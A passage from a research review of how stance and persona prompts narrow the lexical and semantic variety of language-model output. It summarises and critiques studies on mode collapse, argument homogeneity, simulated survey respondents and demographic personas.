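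The profile seems partly responsible for this. When Xu and colleagues replaced the full profile with a summary of about 100 tokens, the model's predictions changed sharply at 23% of positions, mostly character-specific terms and marks of style. But part of a name is predictable no matter who is speaking. After "221B Baker", the next word is almost certainly "Street". The comparison with open-ended chat doesn't isolate the persona either, because the conversations covered different topics.

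These profiles are also far longer than a typical persona prompt. The split into two groups weakened for characters with sparse profiles, so "You are an elementary school teacher" probably fixes few of the model's words. A stance prompt supplies no biography. It could fix the sentence that states the position while leaving the reasons open, but we can't tell from the role-play data whether it does.

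### Echoes of the prompt

Models may also repeat the wording of their instructions. The prompt "Argue that a wealth tax is fair" could easily produce a set of posts that all use the word "fair" in the first sentence. An early experiment on required words is relevant, although it didn't specifically count repetition of the prompt's wording. The experiment also tests an assumption behind the mixture arithmetic, that a model told to take one side writes the same texts as it would if it happened to take that side unprompted.

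Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting texts that contain the word "amazing" from Gemma-2B, a small open model. The first was to let the model write 30-token texts with no prompt and keep those that included the word, about one in 435. The second was to train the model to imitate those filtered texts. The third was to prompt for the word. They discarded any text without "amazing" from the second and third sets, so every text in all three sets contains the word.

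| Measure (lower means more variety) | Filtered | Trained | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, two-word sequences | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| Self-BLEU, five-word sequences | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
| Mean similarity of embeddings | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |

The prompted texts were the most alike on every measure, with almost five times as much five-word overlap as the filtered set. They tended to be generic and to use "amazing" near the beginning, while the filtered texts discussed particular subjects and used the word at all positions. Every text contained the word, so that requirement can't explain the difference, and the prompt narrowed the output more than the requirement did.

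The trained version produced the word in about 42% of its texts, compared with 0.23% for the original, with almost no loss of variety. A model can therefore satisfy a condition often without becoming repetitive.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues found the same pattern with a requirement closer to a stance. They gave GPT-2 the sad opening of a short story and required a happy ending. Stories that ended happily without a prompt had a mean similarity of 0.876, compared with 0.956 for prompted stories. The prompted stories also turned cheerful sooner. Both models are small and old, and current chat models follow instructions far better, so the size of the effect may be different in current models. The design would still suit stance prompts well, since an experimenter could collect unprompted answers that happen to favour a wealth tax and compare them with answers to "Argue in favour".

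Models can pick up the theme and degree of originality of examples in a prompt without copying their words. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave base models three sample metaphors and let them continue with one of their own. Samples about tides, storms and droughts shifted the new metaphors towards seeds, mist and fog. Another test varied how conventional the samples were. After three familiar ones, 82% of metaphors for time called it a river and another 17% a thief. After three less conventional ones, the river's share fell to 27%, and 71% of the metaphors used neither image. None of the sample images became a favourite.

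By analogy, a stance prompt written in stock phrases might draw out stock arguments, and an unusual one might do the opposite.

### Repeated answers from one persona

A model's answers can vary very little in simulated surveys, where researchers give it a respondent's characteristics and ask it to choose an answer. If each call is a random draw from the opinions of such people, the answers should differ between calls. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with GPT-4o at temperature 1. They combined 20 opinion questions with five personas and ran each of the 100 combinations 50 times. In 57 combinations the model gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave one answer in more than 90% of calls. The mean entropy was 0.145 nats, 9% of the maximum for five options.

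The researchers then varied the prompt from call to call while keeping the persona and the question the same. One method changed the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. Another changed only spacing, punctuation and a short prefix. They also tried a higher temperature with the original prompt.

| Condition | Change in mean entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of answers |
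|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | – | 1.16 |
| New option order, phrasing and persona position | +0.417 | 1.75 |
| New spacing, punctuation and prefix | +0.003 | 1.16 |
| Original prompt, temperature 1.5 | +0.069 | 1.24 |

Substantive changes to the prompt therefore increased variety about six times as much as the higher temperature did, and cosmetic changes had almost no effect. Reordering the options counted as a substantive change, although it doesn't alter the question's meaning. In a related test on 13 questions, reordering alone brought the answers closer to real survey results by about as much as rephrasing alone did.

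The mixture formula helps explain the gain. Each call used one of 36 versions of the prompt at random, so the version is $S$. Total entropy can rise by 0.417 nats even if each version always gets the same answer, as long as the answers differ between versions. Jang and colleagues describe their method similarly, as a way to land each call on a different deterministic answer. Fifty calls spread over 36 versions are too few to measure the variety within a single version. The gain was measured across the whole set of prompts, so it doesn't mean that any one prompt became less repetitive.

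The more varied answers were also closer to real survey results. Across 100 questions, the average error fell from 0.46 to 0.36, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Democratic and Republican personas differed on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. Asking the model how the public would answer, without personas, lowered the error further, to 0.22. The model can apparently estimate the range of public opinion better than its repeated answers suggest.

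The survey experiment had no condition without a persona, so it can't show that the personas made the model repeat itself. Other tests in the same paper show that models also repeat themselves without a persona. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%. The amount of repetition varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, whereas GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. Personas may also cause repetition, for instance if the model falls back on a stereotype or ignores part of the description.

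Post-training is a likelier general cause. Jang and colleagues told models to produce answers in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured how far the results of 200 calls were from the target. For OLMo-2, an open model with published intermediate versions, the error grew at each stage:

- 0.236 for the base model
- 0.321 after fine-tuning on example answers
- 0.411 after training on preferred answers
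- 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Extra training alone isn't enough to produce this effect. For another model, Qwen2.5, the error was 0.203 for the base version, 0.168 for a version with further pretraining on code, and 0.540 for the version trained to follow instructions. The comparison is complicated by the prompts, which included three worked examples for the base models and none for the chat models. A follow-up gave every version the same prompt and applied only part of the weight change from instruction training. The error rose with the proportion applied, from 0.198 to 0.459 for Qwen2.5.

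Multiple-choice answers are an extreme case, because a model that always selects "strongly agree" could still give different reasons for agreeing. Short free-text answers were more varied. Jang and colleagues put five open survey questions, such as the country's most important problem, to four smaller models 200 times each. With a fixed prompt, the entropy of their answers ranged from 0.38 to 4.81 nats depending on the model and question. Paraphrasing the question raised entropy by 0.98 nats on average, while changing the spacing and punctuation raised it by 0.01. Paraphrasing raised entropy most where the fixed prompt had given the least variety, and lowered it in the two cases that already exceeded 4.6 nats.

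Those two cases show that a new prompt can lower variety as well as raise it, depending on what the model was writing before. The same applies to adding a stance. This method has not yet been used to test longer texts, such as posts and essays.

### How much sameness base models already have

Fortier and colleagues argue that base models also show some of this sameness, and that post-training mostly reveals and strengthens habits learned in pretraining.

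One study sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from four models at successive stages of post-training. Mean similarity was already 0.71 to 0.81 after the first stage, fine-tuning on example answers, and 0.81 to 0.84 by the end. Some of this similarity reflects the shared topic, since answers to one prompt can score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. But most of the final similarity was present before any training on preferences, which limits how much of it evaluators' tastes can explain.

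Three base models completed metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With a plain introduction ("Here is a metaphor about time"), the completions were fairly varied. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." in front made them the most alike of the three main conditions tested. Llama 3.1 then called time a river in 87% of completions, and OLMo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85% and 76%. A few words in the voice of an assistant were enough to make the completions more alike without any post-training, which fits the finding that the default assistant is the most predictable character in post-trained models.

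The size of this effect is uncertain because many completions from the plain introduction didn't follow the "time is a river" pattern, and a more uniform format raises similarity by itself. The models also didn't strongly favour one image for every concept. The most common image for nostalgia appeared in only 16–31% of completions, depending on the model, and the most common image for hope in 29–34%.

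Fortier and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can make a model favour a particular metaphor. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The model still clearly favoured particular metaphors for most of those topics. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. The added metaphor appeared in 48–92% of later outputs when it was already the model's most common one for that topic, but in 1–12% when it had been the sixth most common. Food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, did not become common.

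The paper concludes that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Its results are less absolute, since the model did adopt the sandwich metaphor after five to seven repetitions. Commercial fine-tuning data is also much larger than the paper's and may repeat certain arguments many times. The experiment suggests that a model given a stance prompt will lean towards arguments already common in its pretraining data, but the evidence is weak because it covers only metaphors about five abstract nouns.

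The results were different for stories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) collected stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Another model labelled each story's setting, genre, main character and five other features, and the researchers measured variety by the entropy of the labels. Variety increased with model size in the base versions but generally decreased in the post-trained ones, so the gap between them widened. Asking for several different stories in one reply narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

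The two findings are compatible. A base model can use the same metaphor for time again and again and still write a wide range of stories, because there are only a few well-known metaphors for time, while writing a story involves many independent choices. Arguments about a wealth tax probably fall in between, because there are a handful of standard points but many possible examples, audiences and ways of combining them.

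Springer and colleagues trace the loss of variety in stories to the fine-tuning data. They trained models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics, and models trained on more varied sets produced more varied output. Fine-tuning on more examples of the usual kind reduced variety, because the model matched a narrow collection more closely.

Changing the training method prevented much of the loss of variety. The new method added short tags to the pretraining text, describing the topic, location and other features of each passage. During fine-tuning, the model learned to write answers that fitted the tags, but not which tags to choose, so its choice of subject stayed close to what it had learned in pretraining. For the largest model tested, with 2.5 billion parameters, the entropy score for stories was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and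 8.30 with the new method.

The variety depended on drawing new tags for each story. When the researchers had the same model write without tags, its score fell to 7.01, close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. A reused stance prompt supplies the same partial plan each time, so any remaining variety must come from choices the prompt leaves open, such as which reasons to give and which examples to use.

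## Experiments that hold one stance fixed

No published experiment appears to have added only a stance instruction, such as "Argue in favour", and compared both the wording and the meaning of the output with text generated without it. The closest studies combine the stance with a biography, convey it through an example, or request several arguments in one reply.

*Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024) prompted models to answer hate speech in ways that would lead to a chosen outcome, such as a more civil conversation. The type-token ratio of the replies fell significantly, while a measure of novelty rose. These results are only indirect evidence about stance prompts, because an intended outcome is not a position on an issue.

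### Model essays in public debates

The most detailed evidence comes from *Argument Collapse*, which compares model essays with human writing. Kim and colleagues used 195 debates from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which invited contributors each answered a question in about 350 words. These debates contained 1,039 human essays. They also used 61 forums from the magazine *Boston Review*, with 448 responses of about 1,150 words each. They left out debates whose answers change quickly, because the models would know about events that happened after the human contributors wrote.

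Five models wrote 23,381 essays at temperature 1: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7. They did so under three conditions:

- In the vanilla condition, the model received only the debate question and wrote one essay per call. This is unconditioned generation.
- In the diversified condition, the model wrote a whole set of essays in one reply, with instructions to vary the stance, central claim, supporting arguments and structure as much as possible.
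- In the position-guided condition, the model received the background, central claim and tone of one human writer, and wrote a single essay as that person.

The position-guided prompt is much more specific than "Argue in favour". In a debate about restricting access to crowded national parks, for example, one human writer's central claim was that the park service should raise entrance fees. A model given that claim has less freedom than one told only to oppose restrictions.

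Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments. It then rated every pair of arguments in a debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues counted the top two ratings as a match. On a test set of 100 pairs of main arguments, the model's match decisions agreed with those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

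### The unique rate

An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its comparison group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size. The unique rate is the expected share of unique arguments in a random sample of $m$ arguments from a group of $n$:

$$U_m = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}, \qquad s_i = \binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{n-1}{m-1}$$

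Here $d_i$ is the number of other arguments that match argument $i$, and the score $s_i$ is the chance that a sample containing argument $i$ includes none of those matches. The numerator counts the ways to fill the rest of the sample without any of them, and the denominator counts all the ways to fill it.

Suppose a group has five arguments about a wealth tax, and the argument that it would fund schools matches one of the others. A sample of three that includes the schools argument also includes two of the other four, which can be chosen in six ways. Three of those six pairs leave out the matching argument, so the schools argument scores 3/6, or 0.5.

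Its match also scores 0.5. If the other three arguments match nothing, they score 1 each, and the group's unique rate is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5, or 0.8. For a sample of all five it would be 0.6. A higher rate means more variety in what the essays argue. Kim and colleagues did not measure lexical variety.

### Main arguments without a stance prompt

In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the vanilla ones. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. The difference also appeared in six recent forums (84.0% against 35.6%). Some of these took place after certain models' training data ended, so memorisation of the debates probably doesn't explain the difference.

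The 3.4% is based on one representative main argument per model, so it measures how similar the five models' typical answers are to each other. A single model's repeated answers could vary more or less. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, the representative argument from all five models was that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument.

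Most vanilla essays took a side, unlike the balanced answers that chat models usually give to a plain question. In debates with two clear sides, 56.1% supported the proposition, 34.5% opposed it and 9.4% were neutral. The human essays were more evenly split, with 49.7% in support, 43.1% opposed and 7.2% neutral, and more of them took a strong position (76.1%, compared with 63.4% of the vanilla essays). So asking for an opinion essay can produce something like a mixture of stances. But these percentages combine many debates, and in any one debate the models may all favour the same side. If so, prompting for that side would remove little variety.

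Asking for diverse essays made the models' arguments considerably more varied. Within a single model's set of diversified essays, between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of the main arguments were unique, compared with about 62% for human writers by the same measure. But a typical model's set covered only about half of the main arguments that people had made, and many of its other arguments were ones that no human writer in the debate had used.

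A model that writes a whole set of essays in one call has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them, which isn't possible with separate calls. Even then, the gain in variety can be small. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), telling each speaker to contribute something new lowered the similarity to earlier arguments by at most 0.027.

### Supporting arguments for the same claim

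Kim and colleagues compared the reasons given for the same claim, using 16 *New York Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models had made substantially the same main argument. They calculated the unique rate for the supporting arguments. The table also gives the rates under a stricter definition of a match, which counts only equivalent arguments.

| Essays compared | Unique, usual definition | Unique, strict definition |
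|---|---|---|
| Different human writers | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Five models, vanilla | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Five models, diversified | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| Five models, one writer's profile | 6.8% | 56.4% |
| One model, different writers' profiles | 18.4% | 72.7% |

The five groups rank in the same order under both definitions, but the human rate is 4.5 times the vanilla rate under the usual definition and only about 1.5 times under the strict one. The models' supporting arguments were often related but not interchangeable.

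The human figure may also be higher than is typical of people who share an opinion. Editors invited these contributors, presumably in part because they had different things to say. Ordinary supporters of a policy who post about it online may repeat each other more.

Position-guided essays were little better than vanilla ones at reproducing the reasons people gave. Under the usual definition, the overlap between the human and model supporting arguments was 42.9% for position-guided essays and 43.8% for vanilla ones. Under the strict definition, it was 12.8% for position-guided essays and 9.7% for vanilla ones. The profile described the writer and their beliefs, but the models rarely gave the reasons that such a person had used. The models' reasons tended to be general, such as an appeal to what "research indicates", while people more often cited a particular case or a concrete measure like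 physically separated bicycle lanes.

The essays' structure also changed little. In position-guided essays, 89.1% of paragraphs were mainly argument, rather than explanation, narration or description, compared with 71.5% in human essays. A uniform structure could raise similarity scores that are based on whole texts, even when the essays' arguments differ.

### Why 6.8% against 9.1% is not a clean test

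The unique rate was 9.1% for five models with no profile and 6.8% when all five received the same profile. Under the strict definition, the rates were 60.6% and 56.4%. Both drops would be expected if fixing a position narrows the output. However, Kim and colleagues treat the low rate as a check that the models follow the profile, and several features of the comparison make it a poor estimate of a stance prompt's effect.

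For each model, the researchers chose the most central vanilla essay from the group sharing the model's most common main argument, and they kept only debates in which the five chosen essays agreed. These essays are probably more alike than randomly chosen ones. If so, 9.1% understates the variety of unconditioned output, and the profile's true effect is larger than it appears.

Because of this selection, the comparison also cannot measure one of the main ways a stance prompt could reduce variety, which is by excluding other main arguments. The vanilla essays in the comparison already share a main argument.

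The profile contains a claim, a background and a tone, so any of the three could have caused the difference. The difference is also only 2.3 percentage points across 16 debates, and it has no confidence interval.

The study also did not give one model the same profile repeatedly, which is necessary to measure variety within a condition. The 6.8% figure pools five models, and the 18.4% figure pools several profiles. One model with one profile would probably score no higher than 6.8%, since pooling models usually increases variety, but nobody has measured this.

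### Essays on the same side and on opposite sides

A separate analysis in *Argument Collapse* shows how much it matters to compare only essays on the same side. It covers 26 debates in which both people and models had argued strongly for each side. From each model, Kim and colleagues took one diversified essay in favour and one against. For every pair of essays, they calculated the share of each essay's supporting arguments that matched one in the other essay, then averaged the two shares.

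| Writers | Both in favour | Both against | Opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40.5% | 35.0% | 6.5% |
| Models | 66.3% | 60.0% | 12.7% |

In a large pool of essays split evenly between the two sides, the expected overlap between two essays drawn at random is about 22% for people and 38% for models. If all the essays argue the same side, the overlap rises to about 38% for people and 63% for models, a larger increase in percentage points for models.

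Human essays from one side overlap as much as model essays from both sides (38% in each case). Comparing these two sets would wrongly suggest that people and models are equally repetitive, because only the human essays are limited to one side.

These essays came from a prompt that asked for variety, and the researchers sorted them by stance afterwards, so essays written to a stance prompt may overlap more or less. Some overlap between opposing sides is reasonable. In a debate about allowing doping in sport, model essays on both sides argued that wealthy athletes and nations have an advantage. One essay attributed this to the current testing system, and the other said legalisation would make the problem worse.

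### Evaluators favour common arguments

Kim and colleagues tested whether six automatic evaluators reward common arguments. Across 102 debates, they compared essays that shared their main argument with another essay in the same pool to essays whose main argument was unique.

All six evaluators favoured the shared arguments. Shared arguments won 59–75% of debates among human essays and 62–72% among diversified model essays, depending on the evaluator. All twelve results were statistically significant except a creative-writing evaluator's preference among the human essays.

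Two of the evaluators are reward models trained on general human preferences. Developers use such models to score answers during post-training. The result therefore supports the idea that post-training favours standard arguments, but doesn't establish it, because Kim and colleagues did not train a model with these evaluators and measure its output. Common arguments may also be common because they are good. An evaluator that scored argument quality on 15 dimensions preferred them in 62% of debates when comparing human essays and 64% when comparing model essays.

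### Simulated supporters and opponents on Reddit

*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025) comes closer to the missing experiment in one respect, because it measured both wording and meaning with and without a fixed stance. The study simulated political discussion using 2016 threads from two Reddit forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Hillary Clinton. The researchers removed a comment from each thread and had GPT-4 write a replacement. The sample had 5,488 comments by 387 users in the Trump forum and 5,220 by 100 users in the Clinton forum.

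Every prompt to GPT-4 included the conversation up to the missing comment. The condition without a persona added nothing about the user, and another condition added the real user's comments from 2015. The supporting and opposing conditions instead added one invented comment that strongly praised or attacked the forum's candidate. In each of these two conditions, the comment was the same for every user in the forum. GPT-4 therefore had to infer from an example which stance the new comment should take.

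The comments often did not match the stance of the history in the prompt. With a supportive history, just over half of the comments favoured the candidate. With a hostile history, fewer than 30% opposed the candidate and many of the rest were neutral, so many comments in a set labelled "opposing" do not oppose anyone.

To compare meanings, Cirulli and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each simulated user's comments and compared these averages between users. Users with a supportive or hostile history tended to be more similar to each other than those in the other conditions. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, comments written without a history were spread across the whole area occupied by generated comments, while those from each of the other conditions clustered together. Such maps distort distances, so the similarity scores are better evidence.

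The type-token ratio also fell when GPT-4 received a history:

| Source of comments | Trump forum | Clinton forum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no history | 0.613 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4, supporting history | 0.556 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4, opposing history | 0.570 | 0.462 |
| GPT-4, real user's history | 0.562 | 0.422 |
| Real comments | 0.509 | 0.443 |

The invented histories lowered the ratio by 6–9%. Real histories lowered it by 8% in the Trump forum and 14% in the Clinton forum, even though they differed from user to user, so the drop may have little to do with stance. Longer comments would also reduce the ratio, but the published features include sentence length and not comment length. Another measure pointed the other way, because word and phrase frequencies fell most slowly in the comments with a supportive history, which usually indicates a more even use of vocabulary.

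Averaging the embeddings can reveal a shared theme, but it also removes the variety among each user's own comments. If every comment by a supporter includes a similar sentence of praise, the users' averages will move closer together even if the comments are otherwise quite different. Averaging may also explain why Clinton users were more alike than Trump users in both the real and the simulated data. Clinton users had about 52 comments each, compared with 14 for Trump users, and averages of more comments tend to lie closer together. Comparisons within one forum avoid this problem because every condition has the same users and threads.

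The invented comments about Trump also mistakenly refer to his time in office, which had not begun in 2016. If GPT-4 picked up this theme, the theme would have made the comments more alike for a reason unrelated to stance.

The simulation used a temperature of 0, so the differences among comments came almost entirely from the threads they replied to. The study is therefore evidence about one stance across many conversations, which is what a network of fake accounts would produce. Ten answers to one question could behave differently. The study supports the view that a fixed stance narrows meaning, but its evidence for narrower wording is weaker and less specific.

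### Vocabulary in small and large samples

Comparisons of vocabulary variety can reverse as the sample grows. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared tweets by real users with replies that models wrote while simulating users of known political leaning. It tracked a logarithmic version of the type-token ratio while adding tweets to the sample. The models' replies tended to have the more varied vocabulary in small samples, especially for Democratic and Republican users, but the human tweets did in larger samples.

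This pattern would arise if each reply used a wide range of words but different replies used the same ones. Checking only a handful of posts could then miss repetition that is obvious in a few hundred. Giving the models examples of a user's writing brought their vocabulary closer to the human level.

In the human tweets, Democratic and Republican users had similar lexical variety, and neutral users had more. Some narrowing of vocabulary may therefore come with partisanship itself, which is another reason to compare one-sided model output with writing by real partisans.

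### A stance dataset with a contradictory score

One dataset seems at first to show that generated arguments are more varied than human ones, even with the stance fixed. In *A Benchmark for Cross-Domain Argumentative Stance Classification on Social Media*, Yuan, Xi and Singh (2025) asked GPT-3 for three distinct supporting and three distinct opposing arguments on each of 1,643 claims. They conclude that these arguments had more lexical and semantic variety than arguments from debate websites or from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions.

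The lexical scores, measured by distinct-2, give only partial support for this:

| Stance | ChangeMyView | Debate websites | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.767 |
| Against | 0.674 | 0.719 | 0.770 |
| Neutral | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Overall, as published | 0.774 | 0.719 | 0.863 |

GPT-3's arguments in favour scored lowest of the three sources, and only its opposing arguments scored highest. Its published overall score of 0.863 is higher than its score for any of the three stances. Neither averaging the scores nor pooling the texts could produce that figure, because an average can't exceed the highest score and phrases that recur in more than one group can only lower the ratio. The simple average of GPT-3's three scores is 0.787, slightly above the 0.775 for the debate websites. The generated arguments were also shorter, averaging 56 words compared with more than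 100, and short texts tend to score higher.

The semantic scores are harder to interpret because the paper defines them in two contradictory ways. They are 0.84 for ChangeMyView, 0.86 for the debate websites and 0.91 for GPT-3. A figure caption defines the score as 1 minus cosine similarity, which would make GPT-3's arguments the most varied, but the main text defines it as the average cosine similarity, which would make them the least varied. The version in the conference proceedings has the same contradiction.

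The caption is probably right. Elsewhere in their method, Yuan and colleagues describe arguments with a similarity of 0.3 to 0.5 to a claim as moderately similar, which makes sense if average similarity is between 0.09 and 0.16 but would be strange if it were above 0.8. This is only an inference, and they never resolve the question.

Even if the score measures variety, it may reflect variety of topic more than variety of argument. An average over the whole collection mostly compares texts about different claims, such as Halloween costumes and nuclear weapons. A wider range of topics would therefore raise the score even if the arguments for every claim were predictable. The dataset also has no answers generated without a stance instruction, so it cannot show what the instruction changed.

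### Several opinions from one request

An earlier comparison did find that GPT-4 could list about as wide a range of reasons as people. For *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (2023), researchers asked crowd workers for at least three opinions agreeing and three disagreeing with each of a set of statements, including 100 about everyday social norms and 67 from ChangeMyView. GPT-4 identified the main considerations behind each opinion, and the researchers grouped similar ones. GPT-4 and people had roughly the same number of groups per statement, although GPT-4 produced slightly fewer opinions.

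The result is for an older model, and GPT-4 analysed its own opinions as well as the human ones. The result is compatible with the repetition in *Argument Collapse*, because a model that can list six reasons for a wealth tax may still choose the same two whenever it writes a short post in favour. A list from a single request cannot show how often that happens.

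## Experiments with personas of groups and individuals

Most researchers who study persona prompts compare the model's output with real people's answers, and few compare it with output generated without a persona. Their results are therefore better evidence of whether simulated people vary as much as real ones than of whether a persona makes a model's output less varied.

### Portrayals of demographic groups

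Early work mainly studied stereotypes. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write first-person descriptions of people from 15 groups, each combining one of five races or ethnicities with one of three genders. One prompt was "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Each model wrote 90 descriptions per group, 2,700 in total.

The researchers compared the Black and White personas with descriptions that Black and White Americans had written for an earlier study. They counted words from two published lists of racial stereotypes and found more of them in the generated text than in the human-written descriptions. However, the models used a smaller range of the listed words, including "tall" and "athletic" but never "lazy" or "violent". The models were more repetitive in their use of stereotype words, although the words they repeated were mostly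 favourable.

The groups' descriptions were also easy to tell apart. After removing explicit references to race and gender, Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise each group, with a mean accuracy of 96% on GPT-4's descriptions. If that is an average over yes-or-no classifiers, it is not much better than the 93% a classifier would get by always answering "no", since each group is one of 15. Differences between groups make the pooled descriptions more varied, but the 90 descriptions of any one group could still be nearly identical.

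### Personas that combine a group with an opinion

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, measured the variety of generated opinions within each condition. Each persona combined a demographic and an opinion from US survey data, such as a political liberal who opposes military expansion. They asked seven models for statements that such a person would agree with but others might not, and collected 50 statements per persona. GPT-4 judged whether each statement took the requested side.

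The table shows four of the models. The second column gives the share of statements that took the requested side, for political personas whose opinion is typical of their group. The third column gives the mean cosine distance between statements from the same prompt, averaged over all personas.

| Model | On the requested side | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 70B, trained on example answers | 86.3% | 0.535 |
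| Tülu 2 70B, trained on preferred answers | 90.6% | 0.478 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 94.1% | 0.415 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100.0% | 0.186 |

The models that most reliably kept to the requested side wrote the least varied statements. Liu and colleagues left out statements on the wrong side before measuring distance, so the other models' greater variety didn't come simply from arguing against the persona. The two versions of Tülu, an open model built on Llama 2, are the clearest comparison, because Llama 2 Chat has the same base but different training data, and GPT-3.5 is a different model.

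Another score compared the content of the statements more directly. It runs from −1, when every statement implies the others, to 1, when they all contradict each other. GPT-3.5 scored −0.45, apparently because it restated the same few points, while the other six models scored close to 0.

The share of statements on the requested side was 9.7 percentage points lower for unusual combinations, such as a liberal who wants a larger military, than for typical ones. Some statements gave the group's usual opinion instead. Among the statements that took the requested side, those for unusual combinations were slightly less varied, with a mean distance of 0.416 compared with 0.431, although the confidence intervals overlap.

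Liu and colleagues also collected statements for each opinion with no demographic attached, which is close to a plain stance prompt. But they averaged diversity only over personas that combine an opinion with a demographic, so the averages don't show how adding a demographic changes the variety of statements that share an opinion.

### One hundred answers per group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) made the most direct comparison between model personas and people from the same groups, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They recruited 3,200 people from 16 overlapping groups defined by race, gender, age or disability, and told four models to "speak from the perspective of" someone in each group. The questions covered life as a member of the group, political issues such as immigration, and whether a message was offensive. For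 each question, they compared 100 answers from a model with 100 from people in the group, after removing words that named the identity.

They used four measures of diversity:

- the share of words and two-word sequences in an answer that appeared in fewer than 5% of the other 99
- the mean cosine distance between answers
- the total variance of the embeddings
- the number of categories the answers covered, out of five

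The models' answers were less diverse than people's for nearly every combination of model, group and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of the five categories.

The four measures are not four independent confirmations. Total variance is almost the same quantity as mean cosine distance if every embedding has a length of 1. For the categories, people classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers, so part of that gap could come from differences in how people and GPT-3.5 sorted answers. The first two measures have neither problem and capture wording and meaning separately, so the finding looks solid for models available in 2023.

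Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 brought it above the human level on the word measure, but the text was partly nonsense and still scored below people's on the other three measures. One of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on a dataset without moralising answers and was also less diverse than people, so safety training doesn't seem to fully explain the gap.

Some examples suggest how a group persona can make answers alike. Models' answers about being non-binary often focused on other people ignoring one's pronouns, whereas a human participant explained that they used two sets of pronouns and found the matter complicated. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. If a model raises the same theme for an identity whatever the question, its answers for that group will resemble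 each other and differ from everyone else's.

Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test that did include a condition without a persona. They asked three questions, including one about the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities, and collected 99 answers per condition. In each persona condition, 33 answers came from each of three personas of one type, such as three star signs or three age groups. The prompt with no persona tended to give the narrowest range of answers, and short invented biographies usually gave the widest.

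Part of the biographies' advantage on one measure came from answers that repeated personal details from the prompt. The test also pooled three personas, so its result resembles the gain *Breaking Homogeneity* found from assigning different personas. It can't show how varied 99 answers from a single persona would be. Still, it shows that persona output can be both less varied than human answers and more varied than unconditioned output.

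### A simulated population of 1,144

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas with more attributes produce more individualized answers. They used 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes that included age, occupation, hobbies, political leaning and personality. They combined the attributes at random and removed impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual ones.

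Eight models answered as every persona in three tasks. They rated 44 items on a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5, gave similar ratings for 131 moral dilemmas, and wrote three self-introductions per persona. Only the questionnaire had human answers for comparison, from 2,058 people in the United States.

Xiao and colleagues treated each set of 44 ratings as a point in a space with 44 dimensions. They used three measures to compare the distribution of simulated people with that of real people.

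*Coverage* measures how much of the human range the personas reach. The researchers drew a sphere around each real person, just large enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbours, and calculated the proportion of spheres that contained at least one persona.

*Uniformity* measures how evenly the personas are spread over the region they occupy. It compares the distance from random points to the nearest persona with the distance between personas and their nearest neighbours. Irregularly scattered personas score about 0.5. The score moves towards 1 when personas form tight clusters, because most random points then fall in the gaps, and towards 0 when they form a regular grid.

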